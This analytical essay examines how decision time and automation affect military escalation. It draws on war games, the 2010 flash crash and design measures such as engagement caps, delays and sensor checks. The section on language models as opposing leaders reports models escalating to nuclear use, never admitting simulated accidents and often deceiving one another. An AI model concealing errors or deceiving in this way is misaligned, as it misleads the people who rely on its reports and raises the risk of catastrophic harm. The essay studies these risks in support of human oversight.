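In a war game, players act as leaders or commanders responding to a fictional crisis. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a game about a future confrontation involving the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and North Korea. All the main powers had autonomous military systems.

Players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings to show resolve. Wong and colleagues report that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation during the game. They also conclude that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially an opponent's attempt to calm a crisis.

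The game is useful for showing how escalation could happen. A player may let a system act on its own to send a political signal, and the system may then respond before the player can reconsider. The game is much weaker evidence that real systems would behave this way, because people decide how the imaginary weapons in a tabletop game react, and different assumptions could produce a different outcome.

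Jacquelyn Schneider's crisis games include many more players. *Wargames as Data* (2023) describes her International Crisis War Game, in which experts form a national security cabinet and spend three hours responding to a crisis between fictional countries. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report results from 580 players. Some teams knew they had an exploit, a cyber weapon that could attack a weakness in the enemy's nuclear command system. Some learned that their own system might be vulnerable.

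Players did not respond to their own vulnerability by rushing into a nuclear first strike, as a simple version of Schelling's theory might suggest. Some teams instead gave commanders advance authority to launch or automated the response. In a real crisis, those measures would speed up the response and leave fewer chances to catch a false alarm. The greater danger came from teams that were too confident in an exploit and used it in an aggressive campaign against the enemy's nuclear forces. Schwartz and Horowitz note that in one scenario, 11 to 21 percent of teams with an exploit launched a nuclear attack.

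Schneider also worked on a later game with AI-enabled forces, which Max Lamparth and colleagues describe in *Human vs. Machine* (2024). Its players were 214 national security experts, who worked in teams on a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Lamparth and colleagues designed the study to compare the experts' decisions with those of language models in the same crisis, not to test the effect of longer or shorter deadlines.

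### When a rival's AI is unknown

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a 2023 experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience. They advised a nuclear-armed country whose ally was in a territorial dispute with a nuclear-armed rival. One group received intelligence on how far the rival had integrated AI into its armed forces and government, while the other was told that this was unknown.

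Players made decisions in three rounds, as the scenario moved from a diplomatic crisis to widespread conventional attacks on their bases and warning radars. The rival escalated in every round, whatever the players did. The two groups did not differ significantly in how forcefully they responded in the first round, and they gave similar estimates of the nuclear risk in the later rounds. In the third round, however, players who did not know the rival's AI capabilities chose significantly more aggressive conventional attacks.

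In discussions, some players who knew about the rival's AI wanted to disrupt the systems that helped the rival's leaders decide, hoping to slow the crisis and prevent retaliation at machine speed. In a real crisis this could backfire, because a government that loses its ability to assess an attack may fear that a nuclear strike is next.

CSIS interprets the lack of a difference in the first round as evidence against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. But with only 29 players, the experiment could have missed a large effect. If 30 percent of one group had chosen an aggressive response, a standard test would have been likely to detect a difference only if about 80 percent of the other group had done so. No group faced a rival without AI, so the experiment compared only knowing and not knowing about the rival's AI. CSIS calls for more players and more levels of AI capability.

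### What a few games can measure

A single game that ends in escalation shows that its players could reach that outcome, but it gives almost no information about how often others would. One escalation in one game is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. Even ten games without any escalation would not rule out a rate of one in four. Players in the same game discuss the crisis and influence one another, so adding players improves the estimate less than adding games. A team of five that makes one decision counts as a single observation.

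Hundreds of games would give a more precise rate, but only for the crisis that the designers wrote. Designers usually choose a severe crisis because little would happen in a mild one. The 11 to 21 percent in Schneider's game therefore does not estimate how often real governments would launch in a crisis. *Wargames as Data* also notes that when only one side plays, players do not face the full consequences of their actions. If the rival escalates whatever the players do, as in the CSIS game, restraint cannot work.

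Comparisons between teams in a war game are more informative than how often the teams go to war overall. If teams respond differently to the same crisis when one fact is changed, that fact probably matters, even if all the teams are more aggressive than real leaders would be.

### Whether more time helped

| Study | People | Time allowed | Was time varied by itself? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
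| Nuclear launch simulation | Students and policy professionals | 15 minutes | No comparison reported | Very few chose not to respond, according to Kütt |
| Aircraft identification | 9,000 adults | 10 or 7 seconds before advice | No, difficulty changed too | Slightly more changed answers in harder rounds |
| Same task at West Point | 236 cadets, 702 others | 10 or 7 seconds before advice | No | Cadets followed wrong advice less often |
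| Luggage screening | Laboratory participants | 4.5 or 9 seconds | Yes | More time generally improved accuracy, except when advice followed inspection |
| Traffic clips | 34 adults | 1 to 20 seconds | Yes | More time improved understanding |
| Driving takeover | Simulator drivers | 5 or 7 seconds | Yes | Less time brought faster but worse reactions |
| Automated nuclear threats | 1,860 members of the public, 117 MPs | No deadline tested | No | Automation made threats more credible to the public |
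| RAND game | Players for five countries | Machine speed, as imagined in the game | No | Inadvertent escalation |
| Cyber and nuclear game | 580 experts | 3 hours | No | Vulnerability encouraged delegation and automation |
| CSIS game | 29 experts | Three rounds | No | Unknown AI led to stronger conventional attacks |

The studies that varied decision time are reasonably good evidence that a few more seconds can improve accuracy. In all of them, the extra time let people look longer at useful information that was already in front of them. The studies are poor evidence about a President who has ten more minutes but receives no new information. None measured restraint, so they don't show whether people with more time would be less willing to fire.

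More time could make some people more willing to launch if advisers used it to argue for retaliation. But in the Cuban missile crisis, the first days of discussion made many of Kennedy's advisers less willing to attack.

A launch simulation could separate the effect of time from the effect of evidence by using three groups. One would have 6 minutes to decide and another 20, with identical information. The third would also have 20 minutes, but after 10 of them a radar report would contradict the warning. If only the third group launched less often, the benefit would come from the report rather than the extra time. Researchers would need about 385 people in each group, or about 1,150 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the launch rate from 60 to 50 percent between any two groups.

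## When automated systems react to one another

Even the most hurried participants in the experiments had a few seconds to act. In a flash war, automated systems on both sides would respond to each other too fast for people to follow. The danger would depend on how strongly each system responds as well as how fast.

Suppose a false alarm causes one side to fire, and each response is 20 percent stronger than the attack before it. If officers take a minute to approve each response, there will be five responses in the first five minutes, and the last will be about 2.5 times as strong as the first attack. If machines respond every five seconds, there will be 60 responses in the same five minutes. The last would have to be more than 50,000 times as strong as the first attack, so both sides would run out of weapons long before then.

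If each response is *g* times as strong as the attack before it and comes after a latency *L*, the strength after time *t* is *g*^(*t*/*L*) times that of the first attack. If *g* is below 1, the exchange fades, and faster machines end it sooner. If *g* is above 1, a shorter latency allows more growth before anyone can intervene. Commanders may not know whether *g* is above or below 1, because it depends on the opponent's system as well as their own.

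### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

The best-recorded example of automated systems driving each other out of control comes from the American stock market. The fullest account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and share trading.

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth more than $4 billion, to protect against a falling market. The E-Mini is a futures contract that tracks an index of 500 large American companies. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9 percent of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, whatever the price.

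High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell in fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them, mostly to each other. This raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster, even though almost no one wanted to keep the contracts. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for the worst moments. In about 15 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

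The E-Mini fell by more than 5 percent between 2:41 and 2:45:27, according to the passage of the report that Drum (2010) discusses in *Mother Jones*. At the end, the price dropped 12.75 points, or more than 1 percent, in about half a second. Duffy (2010), the head of CME, the exchange where the E-Mini trades, told the Senate that this drop triggered an automatic five-second pause. No one at the exchange could have decided to stop trading that quickly.

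Trading resumed at 2:45:33. Prices stabilised and then began to rise, although the fund manager's program continued to sell until 2:51. The recovery therefore did not depend on the original seller stopping. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The exchange had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the SEC and CFTC (2010) also dated the rebound from the pause in slides they presented that May. Nobody can know whether buyers would have returned as quickly without the pause.

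The pause did not end the trouble in individual shares. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) described how the selling had spread as traders who profit from price differences between markets moved to other exchanges. Many firms' trading programs had also switched themselves off when prices moved too sharply, which left few buyers. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices over 60 percent away from the shares' value moments before, some at a cent a share. Most prices had recovered by about 3 p.m., and the market closed about 3 percent down.

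When the exchange paused E-Mini trading for everyone, the contract's order book filled up again. Firms that stopped trading separately worsened the shortage of buyers for everyone still trading. The effect of a pause therefore depends on who pauses and whether the others pause too.

Exchanges later cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, according to Lincoln Daily News. They also began a trial of five-minute trading halts for any large company's shares that moved 10 percent within five minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after major news. Traders could see within five seconds that a price was badly out of line, but they would need longer to work out what an unexpected event meant for the economy.

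### How far the comparison with armed forces holds

The crash is good evidence that automated systems can do serious damage together even when each one follows its instructions. The fund manager was trying to reduce a risk, and Chilton found no single culprit. Nobody had designed the feedback between the selling program and the high-frequency traders, and it ran faster than people could follow. Rival military systems could have the same problem, since their designers work in secret and against each other.

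Unforeseen feedback between automated systems can build slowly. Altmann and Sauer describe how two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon in 2011. One program set its price just below the other seller's, while the other set its price about 27 percent above the first seller's. The price took weeks to climb, and one of the sellers noticed and corrected it. Nobody had bought the book at that price, so the error did no harm.

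Opposing armed forces have no shared system that can halt them both, as the exchange halted E-Mini trading and ended the worst of its fall. Altmann and Sauer credit "circuit breakers" set up by monitoring authorities, but the pause came from the exchange's own software, and the market-wide halts that regulators required did not trigger. The exchange could stop everyone because every E-Mini trade passed through its computers. A commander who pauses alone may fear that the enemy will use the time to attack, and no authority can cancel a missile strike afterwards.

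In financial markets, low prices attract buyers, who push prices back up. War has no equally reliable correction. A force that has just lost its radars may look like an easier target, which gives its opponent a reason to keep attacking.

The travel time of weapons can slow escalation between automated systems, but this protection is limited. Suppose two missile batteries are 300 kilometres apart and their missiles fly at one kilometre a second. If each battery responds only when a missile lands, the responses will be five minutes apart, and people will have some chance to intervene. If each responds as soon as its radar detects a launch, both could fire everything they have before the first missile arrives. Travel time gives almost no protection between drone swarms that are close together, or against jamming and cyberattacks.

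### Language models as opposing leaders

Researchers have no comparable record of two rival military systems reacting to each other. Some have asked language models to play leaders in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4, run eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

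That study had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues gave older models and human experts the same simulated US-China crisis. The models and the experts agreed on about half of 21 possible actions. Aggressiveness varied between models, and also depended on whether a model first wrote out a discussion between the players or stated the team's decision directly. If a change in procedure can alter the results this much, a model's behaviour in one game is a poor guide to its behaviour in another.

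*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) builds on this earlier research and reports that two simple, non-technical interventions substantially reduced escalation in a war game. Some of the escalation in the earlier studies may therefore have come from how researchers set up the task.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) is the most detailed study of how a deadline affects language models. Payne, a professor at King's College London, used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

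On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then chose a public signal and a real action without seeing the other's choice for that turn. The signal and the action did not have to match. The models picked from 30 options described in words, which Payne had placed on a hidden scale from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. Announcing that nuclear weapons were "under consideration" scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target scored 450, and a threat to destroy major cities scored 850.

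Nine games were open-ended, with a maximum of 40 turns. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in the open-ended games, where the median of its highest actions was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward. In games with a deadline, the median was 900. It lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of the eight with a deadline.

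| Model | Average action, open-ended | Average action, with deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or more | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 200 | 64% | Twice, both through simulated accidents |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 187 | 198 | 86% | Never |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 183 | 180 | 79% | Once, by choice |

The deadline made little difference to the average actions of Claude and Gemini, so these games do not show that deadlines make language models more aggressive in general. GPT-5.2, however, reached 450 or more in all eight games with a deadline but in only one of the five without. Even with so few games, a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 100 times.

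The scenarios are a more serious problem, because the games with deadlines also had more alarming instructions. In one, the model read that its opponent was about to launch a nuclear attack and that hesitation meant "total annihilation". In another, defeat meant the end of the regime, and the model was instructed to consider all options. Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. He adds that in early rounds GPT-5.2 stayed restrained in the nuclear attack scenario when nothing enforced the deadline. This comparison is better because the scenario was the same, but he gives no figures for it.

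### Nuclear threats, nuclear use and accidents

Press reports have confused nuclear signalling, which includes alerts and threats made without using a weapon, with nuclear use. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* first states that models launched nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, then gives 95 percent as the share of games with nuclear signalling. The article also attributes Gemini's 79 percent rate of tactical nuclear use to GPT-5.2 and does not mention that accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars.

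Payne's paper gives the same figure, 95 percent, for games in which both sides signalled and for games with tactical nuclear use. The second figure seems to include every action at 450 or above. Two of those actions, at 850 and 950, are threats and preparations that do not involve firing a weapon, so the share of games with actual nuclear use may be lower.

The simulated accidents are the part of Payne's study most relevant to inadvertent escalation. Whenever a model chose an action at 125 or above, the software had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps higher. GPT-5.2 chose 950 in one game and 725 in another, and accidents raised both to 1,000. Only the model whose action was replaced was told that the change was unintended.

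Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The software prompted the models to consider telling their opponents, but none did, and opponents treated the accidents as deliberate. India, by contrast, admitted its accidental missile launch within two days. If systems that draft messages in a crisis behaved as these models did, an opponent might never learn that an action was accidental and that restraint was therefore justified. But an honest admission might not have helped in these games, because the models often deceived each other and so had reason to doubt what they were told.

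### A deadline in a prompt is not elapsed time

A limit of 12 turns changed what GPT-5.2 could gain by waiting. It could still do as much computation on the last turn as on the first, and the limit did not cut short any check on a warning. In a game over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 was behind on the final turn and wrote that "there is no future turn to recover". It then chose a tactical nuclear strike and won.

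In Ellsberg's terms, the deadline raised *N*, the loss from holding back when no nuclear attack comes. It did not shorten the time available to resolve a false alarm. Payne's result is therefore some evidence about ultimatums and wars that a government is about to lose, but almost none about a President who has six minutes to decide instead of 12. To test the effect of elapsed time, researchers would have to keep the story and the final turn the same and limit how much a model can compute or how much evidence it receives before it must answer.

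The game's scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and the number of simulated deaths did not affect who won. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. This may reflect how the models reason, but a game that rewards the more forceful side is a poor test of whether they would show restraint.

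These games test what a model chooses when it plays a leader, not how a fielded military system would behave. A fielded system also has sensors, communications, weapons that take time to arrive and often officers who can refuse a recommendation. Many existing air-defence systems follow fixed rules and do not use language models. Payne writes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects them to have a larger role in selecting targets, assessing escalation and communicating in a crisis. His results are most relevant to a crisis in which staff on both sides rely on advice from language models.

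### Testing military systems against each other

A proper test would connect the control software of two opposing forces, or close copies of it, in a real-time simulation that includes recorded sensor errors, communication delays and the travel time of weapons. Researchers would introduce the same false alarm in every run and change only the latency, for example to one second, ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes. They could then measure whether the exchange fades or grows at each latency, and so estimate *g*.

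Some runs should include trained operators who can stop one side's system, to measure how often they stop it in time. Other runs should let only one side pause, because the flash crash suggests that separate pauses can have different effects from a shared one.

The number of runs matters because a dangerous interaction may be rare. Researchers would need about 3,000 runs without a runaway exchange to be 95 percent confident that such exchanges follow fewer than one in 1,000 false alarms. Payne's 21 games are far too few for this, but he has published his code and results, so others can repeat and extend the games.

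Secrecy is a bigger obstacle than cost to testing rival systems together. Rival governments will not share the software that controls their weapons, so each can test its own system only against guesses about the other's. Allies could connect their real systems, which might expose errors like the one that led a Patriot battery to shoot down a British Tornado. Even realistic testing could miss a dangerous interaction. Trading programs had reacted to each other in live markets every day before the crash of 6 May 2010, but the firms that ran them did not foresee it.

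## Design choices that preserve or use time

Rival governments cannot test their systems against each other, so engineers have to plan for errors they have not foreseen. They can lengthen the time available for a decision, shorten the time needed to check a warning, or stop a machine or a hurried officer from acting too soon. Most of these measures have drawbacks, which are usually greatest when the threat is fast.

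| Measure | Effect on time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier detection | Lengthens the window | New sources of false alarms |
| Faster data fusion | Shortens processing time | Can hide disagreement between sensors |
| Independent second sensor | Shortens resolution time | More missed attacks |
| Automatic fire at defined threats only | Cuts latency for those threats | Gaps an enemy can use |
| Cap on automatic engagements | Restores human latency after the first few | Fails against a large salvo |
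| Fixed delay | Sets a minimum latency | Uses up the window |
| Staged response | Short latency for reversible steps, longer for the rest | Early steps may alarm an opponent |
| Recall or abort | Allows correction after firing | An enemy might trigger it |
| More staff | Shortens queues without shortening checks | People and training |

### Seeing an attack sooner

In the 1960s, American generals worried about a Soviet weapon that would travel part of the way round the Earth in orbit before coming down. According to The Space Review, radar might not have detected it until five minutes before impact. Infrared satellites can detect the launch, which extends the warning time by most of the flight. They also introduced a new source of error, sunlight on clouds, which caused Petrov's false alarm.

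Data fusion, which combines measurements from several sensors, can save time too. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) reports that military researchers in China are developing software that combines data from different sensors into a single assessment of whether an object is a ballistic missile. Fusion reduces the effect of noise in any one sensor and keeps working if one fails. But officers still need to see each sensor's own assessment beside the combined one, because the combined one does not show whether satellite and radar agreed.

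Richter and Tom think China probably does not require two independent sensors to agree before a launch. They base this mostly on technical journals and admit that secrecy prevents them from being highly confident.

### What makes a second sensor independent

Two sensors that work on different physical principles can still fail together if they share a computer, and even a rare shared fault would remove most of the protection that Marsh calculated. The computers, communications lines and displays therefore have to be independent too. As PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* describes, officers in June 1980 could reject the false missile counts by reviewing raw sensor data. This worked because the raw data had not passed through the faulty chip.

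Requiring two sensors to agree also means missing more real attacks. If each sensor independently detects 95 percent of attacks, both will detect only about 90 percent. A government with a secure second-strike capability can accept this risk when deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons, because it can still retaliate after an attack it missed. The risk is harder to accept for a ship, which may sink while waiting for a second sensor to confirm an attack.

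Some threats are hard to confirm with two kinds of sensor. Richter and Tom point out that bombers and cruise missiles give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, so satellites may not detect them. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* notes that a missile attack can't be unambiguously identified as nuclear until the end of the missile's flight.

### Limits on automatic fire

A crew can decide in advance what a weapon may shoot at by itself. Scharre's *Army of None* describes how Aegis crews write rules that set how much control a person keeps over the response to each kind of threat. In the most automatic mode, the ship fires at anything that meets the conditions in those rules unless someone stops it.

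American policy exempts supervised systems that defend bases against "time-critical or saturation attacks" from the senior review that other autonomous weapons usually need, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It does not require a human in the loop, although officials often claim that it does, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) explains. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* also requires a weapon to complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further input from the operator.

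Limiting the directions in which a weapon can fire automatically can prevent some accidents. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released decoys to protect itself from an Iraqi missile. The automatic gun on a nearby frigate, USS *Jarrett*, fired at the decoys, and four rounds hit the *Missouri*. A rule against automatic fire towards friendly ships would have prevented this. Conditions on the type of threat help only if they are narrow. Overly broad conditions led a Patriot battery to shoot down a British Tornado. An automatic mode can also expire after, say, ten minutes unless an officer renews it, though a distracted officer might then leave the ship undefended.

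A cap on automatic engagements limits the damage from a false warning. If a fault creates 20 false tracks, a system with a cap of four fires at four of them and then waits for a person. The cap would not have saved Flight 655 or the Tornado, because the first shots destroyed them. It would matter more in a flash war. In the earlier model, where each response is 20 percent stronger than the last, a cap on one side is enough to stop the growth, because the other side's responses can be at most 20 percent stronger than the capped ones. A real opponent might not follow this model and might instead see the cap as a chance to win.

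A cap on automatic shots fails when the threat is real and large, since a ship limited to four such shots cannot automatically stop eight missiles. Designers could therefore leave interceptors almost unlimited and set a very low cap on automatic return fire at the launcher, or ban it. An interceptor that explodes near the ship it defends is much less likely to widen a war than a missile that lands on enemy territory.

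### Delays and reversible first steps

A fixed delay sets a minimum latency before an irreversible step. In the symbols used earlier, a delay *D* gives time to check and still act if

*R* ≤ *D* ≤ *W* − *p*.

A five-minute hold does little good if radar takes seven minutes to confirm an attack, and it prevents any response if the weapon arrives in four. It is better to end the hold early if an independent sensor confirms the attack, because leaders then gain little by waiting.

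Staged responses let people use the waiting time. RSIS distinguishes internal alerts, reversible readiness measures, visible military movements, public signals and commitments to allies. Before acting on a warning from an AI system, it recommends asking whether others can see the response, whether leaders can reverse it, whether it creates commitments that are hard to undo, and whether it closes off options before leaders understand what is happening. Starting bomber engines in June 1980 was easy to reverse but harder to conceal.

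Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, proposes basing the next step on the machine's confidence. High confidence could authorise immediate action, medium confidence would require human review, and low confidence would require more information. This would help allied units respond consistently, but it is a poor rule for irreversible decisions. The Thule radar's computer reported a missile attack with 99.9 percent certainty when the radar had detected the moon. Confidence could reasonably determine how soon a ship turns or starts jamming, but launching a missile at another country should require a person's approval however confident the machine is.

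Even protective steps carry some risk, since the *Missouri*'s decoys set off the *Jarrett*'s gun.

### Recall and self-destruction

A recall or destruct command lets people correct a mistake after firing, and it is more useful the longer the weapon's flight. The operator in Tehran who fired on Flight 752 had about 17 seconds before his first missile reached the plane, while a land-based nuclear missile flies for about half an hour. If the cruise missile that India accidentally fired in 2022 had carried a working destruct device, its crew would have had roughly three minutes to destroy it before it crossed into Pakistan.

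American test missiles carry destruct devices, but nuclear missiles on alert do not. The physicist Sherman Frankel argued in 1990 for adding them, so that a missile launched by accident or without authorisation could be destroyed in flight. The main objection is that an enemy who obtained the destruct codes could use them to destroy a country's nuclear missiles after launch. Leaders might also launch more readily if they believed they could change their minds. The other side would see only incoming missiles and might fire before they were destroyed. These objections are much weaker for conventional missiles, which matter less to a country's survival.

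INSS's *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, from the US National Defense University, asks for cutoffs that work immediately and for warnings early enough that a person can act before harm occurs. A false public alert in Hawaii in January 2018 shows why designers need to prepare corrections in advance. An employee pushed the wrong button during a shift change, sending a missile warning to phones across the islands. According to SpaceWar's *US official defends early warning systems after Hawaii failure*, the system had no automatic way to cancel the message and officials took nearly 40 minutes to send a correction, which is much longer than a missile from North Korea would take to reach Hawaii.

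### Displays that show contrary evidence

Before the *Vincennes* fired, a console showed the aircraft's correct altitude, but nobody looked at it. The US Navy responded to the shootdown with a research programme on decisions under stress, described in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). The programme produced a display with an arrow showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment, what was unknown, and what an officer had to assume to accept the assessment.

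Eight experienced Navy teams each worked through two simulated missions with an early version of the display and two without it. With the display, they identified more of the important aircraft and ships early and were more likely to take defensive action in time. They did not issue more warnings or aim their fire-control radars at more aircraft, either of which could provoke an opponent. This is good evidence that a crew can understand a situation faster without becoming more aggressive. But Morrison and colleagues could not test each panel separately, and their reported measures did not include mistaken attacks on friendly or civilian aircraft.

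Displays need to show contrary evidence prominently because officers tend to explain it away. Liebhaber and Feher report in *Air Threat Assessment* that experienced air-defence staff quickly formed a view of what an aircraft was and then fitted conflicting data into it. They recommend showing the threat as high, medium or low rather than as a number, because officers felt that a number implied a precision it did not have.

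Showing uncertainty can still help. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports an experiment in which displaying the AI's confidence made people more likely to follow correct advice and reject wrong advice. Questions from the AI that prompted reflection also helped, but people still tended to follow its wrong advice. A confidence display depends on an accurate estimate of how likely the AI is to be wrong, and that accuracy is least certain in situations the designers did not foresee.

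### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

People may notice a machine's mistake more easily if they have already formed an opinion. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make meals lower in carbohydrates with advice from an AI. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced but did not eliminate reliance on wrong advice, compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so busy officers might try to get around such checks.

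*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2026) tested how the speed of an AI's advice affects people's judgement in a military task. Seventeen people in virtual reality identified objects beneath a drone while an AI labelled each one as a target or not. When the AI was wrong, people were right 50.2 percent of the time with a fast AI and 61.1 percent with a slow one. Baker and colleagues think the delay gave people time to form their own view. But the slow AI was also more accurate, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of delay from that of reliability.

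Requiring operators to record their own judgment before seeing a computer's answer may help more than simply making them wait. In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) had people write essays with a chatbot. For one group, the chatbot would write text only after they had stated a position and an argument for it. For another, it became available after a matching delay, whatever they had written. When both groups later checked AI-written passages without help, the first group worked faster and found errors about as well. An officer who must first write down what an aircraft might be may therefore gain more than one who only has to wait. The evidence is limited because Su and colleagues recruited the second group separately and studied essay writing rather than military decisions.

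In all three experiments, the delay came before people received the machine's help. None tested a pause between a recommendation and an irreversible action, so they offer only indirect evidence for requiring a delay before a launch.

### Practice with machine errors

Crews can learn that a machine is fallible by seeing it fail in training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes a simulation with 24 people. Those who had experienced missed alarms in training monitored the system more carefully than those who had only been told about them. They overlooked fewer problems but were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. The training included only missed alarms, so crews may also need practice with false ones. The British inquiry into the Tornado shootdown found that Patriot crews had had too little such practice.

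The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions cannot prevent it. This fits Bahner and colleagues' finding that practice reduced one kind of error but not another. Planted errors will probably make crews more careful, but designers should not rely on them in place of an independent sensor. Crews should also practice with them on a separate training system, because the simulated attack that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 caused a real alarm.

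### Enough people to refuse

An officer with a long queue has a reason to approve each recommendation quickly. Suppose 30 recommendations arrive at random each hour and a proper check takes six minutes on average. Three officers could finish 30 checks an hour only if they were never idle, but random arrivals would sometimes leave them idle, so the queue would keep growing. If check times follow the exponential distribution used earlier, a recommendation waits about three minutes on average with four officers. Adding a fifth cuts the average wait to about 43 seconds without shortening any check.

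Commanders also need to treat an unanswered recommendation as a refusal, or an officer too busy to answer will approve attacks by default. Kreps suggests attaching a time stamp, the software version and the supporting evidence to every recommendation. If commanders also recorded when each officer answered, they could see whether approvals took 20 seconds or six minutes, and how often officers refused.

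Requiring a person's approval means little if that person lacks time to consider the decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* questions how much control people have when they must decide so quickly that they have to rely on AI.

### A ship and a nuclear command centre

Suppose a ship's radar detects four missiles 24 kilometres away, flying just above the sea at 300 metres a second. They will hit in 80 seconds. The ship can launch one interceptor every 15 seconds, and each must launch at least 10 seconds before impact to be of use. To engage all four missiles, the ship must launch its first interceptor within 25 seconds of detection. The computer takes 5 seconds to classify the missiles, which leaves 20 seconds before the first launch deadline.

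A compulsory delay of 30 seconds would move the four launches to 35, 50, 65 and 80 seconds, so the fourth missile would hit the ship. The delay would probably not help the crew, because half a minute is unlikely to bring new evidence about four fast, low objects. The captain could make better use of the hours before the attack, for example by restricting automatic fire to objects below 50 metres and faster than 200 metres a second. This rule would exclude a climbing airliner but might include a friendly fighter flying low, so the crew would also need to set aside a safe route for returning aircraft.

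Suppose a satellite warns a nuclear command centre of missiles that would land in 25 minutes. Launching takes 3 minutes, so leaders must decide by minute 22 if they are to launch before the missiles land. Radar can check the warning after 10 minutes, and a rule forbids any launch for the first 12. When the rule lifts, the leaders have a radar report and 10 minutes to decide, and they have lost no missiles by waiting because nothing has landed. During the wait, staff can move leaders to safety and get bombers into the air.

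If false alarms take four minutes to resolve on average, as in the earlier example, 37 percent are still unresolved after four minutes but only 5 percent after 12. The rule therefore helps most if frightened leaders would otherwise have acted early, and makes no difference if they would have waited anyway.

*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) reports a similar contrast in a civilian experiment. Its 393 participants had either 10 or 30 minutes to write a reasoned decision based on conflicting documents. With 30 minutes, people who started without a language model wrote better essays than those who had one from the start, but with 10 minutes they wrote worse ones. Thinking independently first is a good rule for a command centre with time to deliberate, but a ship's crew with little time may do better with the machine's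 help from the beginning.

The important difference between the two cases is whether useful evidence can arrive before the deadline, not whether the weapons are nuclear. If the nuclear missiles came from a nearby submarine and arrived in 10 minutes, the 12-minute rule would force the government to ride out the attack. Engineers cannot settle whether the government should accept that, because it is a question of nuclear posture.

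### Would an opponent exploit the delay?

An enemy who knows about a delay may try to finish an attack before the delay ends. This objection is decisive for the ship, but its strength for the command centre depends on how much of the retaliation the enemy could prevent.

Suppose an attacker expects a loss of 120 if it is struck first and 100 if it strikes first and the defender launches promptly. Its threshold for striking first, *S*/*F*, is 100/120, or about 0.83. If the defender waits but has most of its weapons on submarines at sea, the attacker's loss from striking first might fall only to 90 and the threshold to 0.75. If most are in silos that the attacker can destroy during the wait, the loss might fall to 30 and the threshold to 0.25. A delay therefore greatly increases the incentive to strike first only when the defender's forces are vulnerable and the missiles arrive before the delay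 ends.

The delay can also lower *p*, the attacker's estimate of the chance that it will be struck. That estimate includes the risk that the defender will launch on a false alarm. An attacker that believes the defender will delay has less reason to fear such a launch, and so less reason to strike first. This effect could outweigh a small fall in the threshold.

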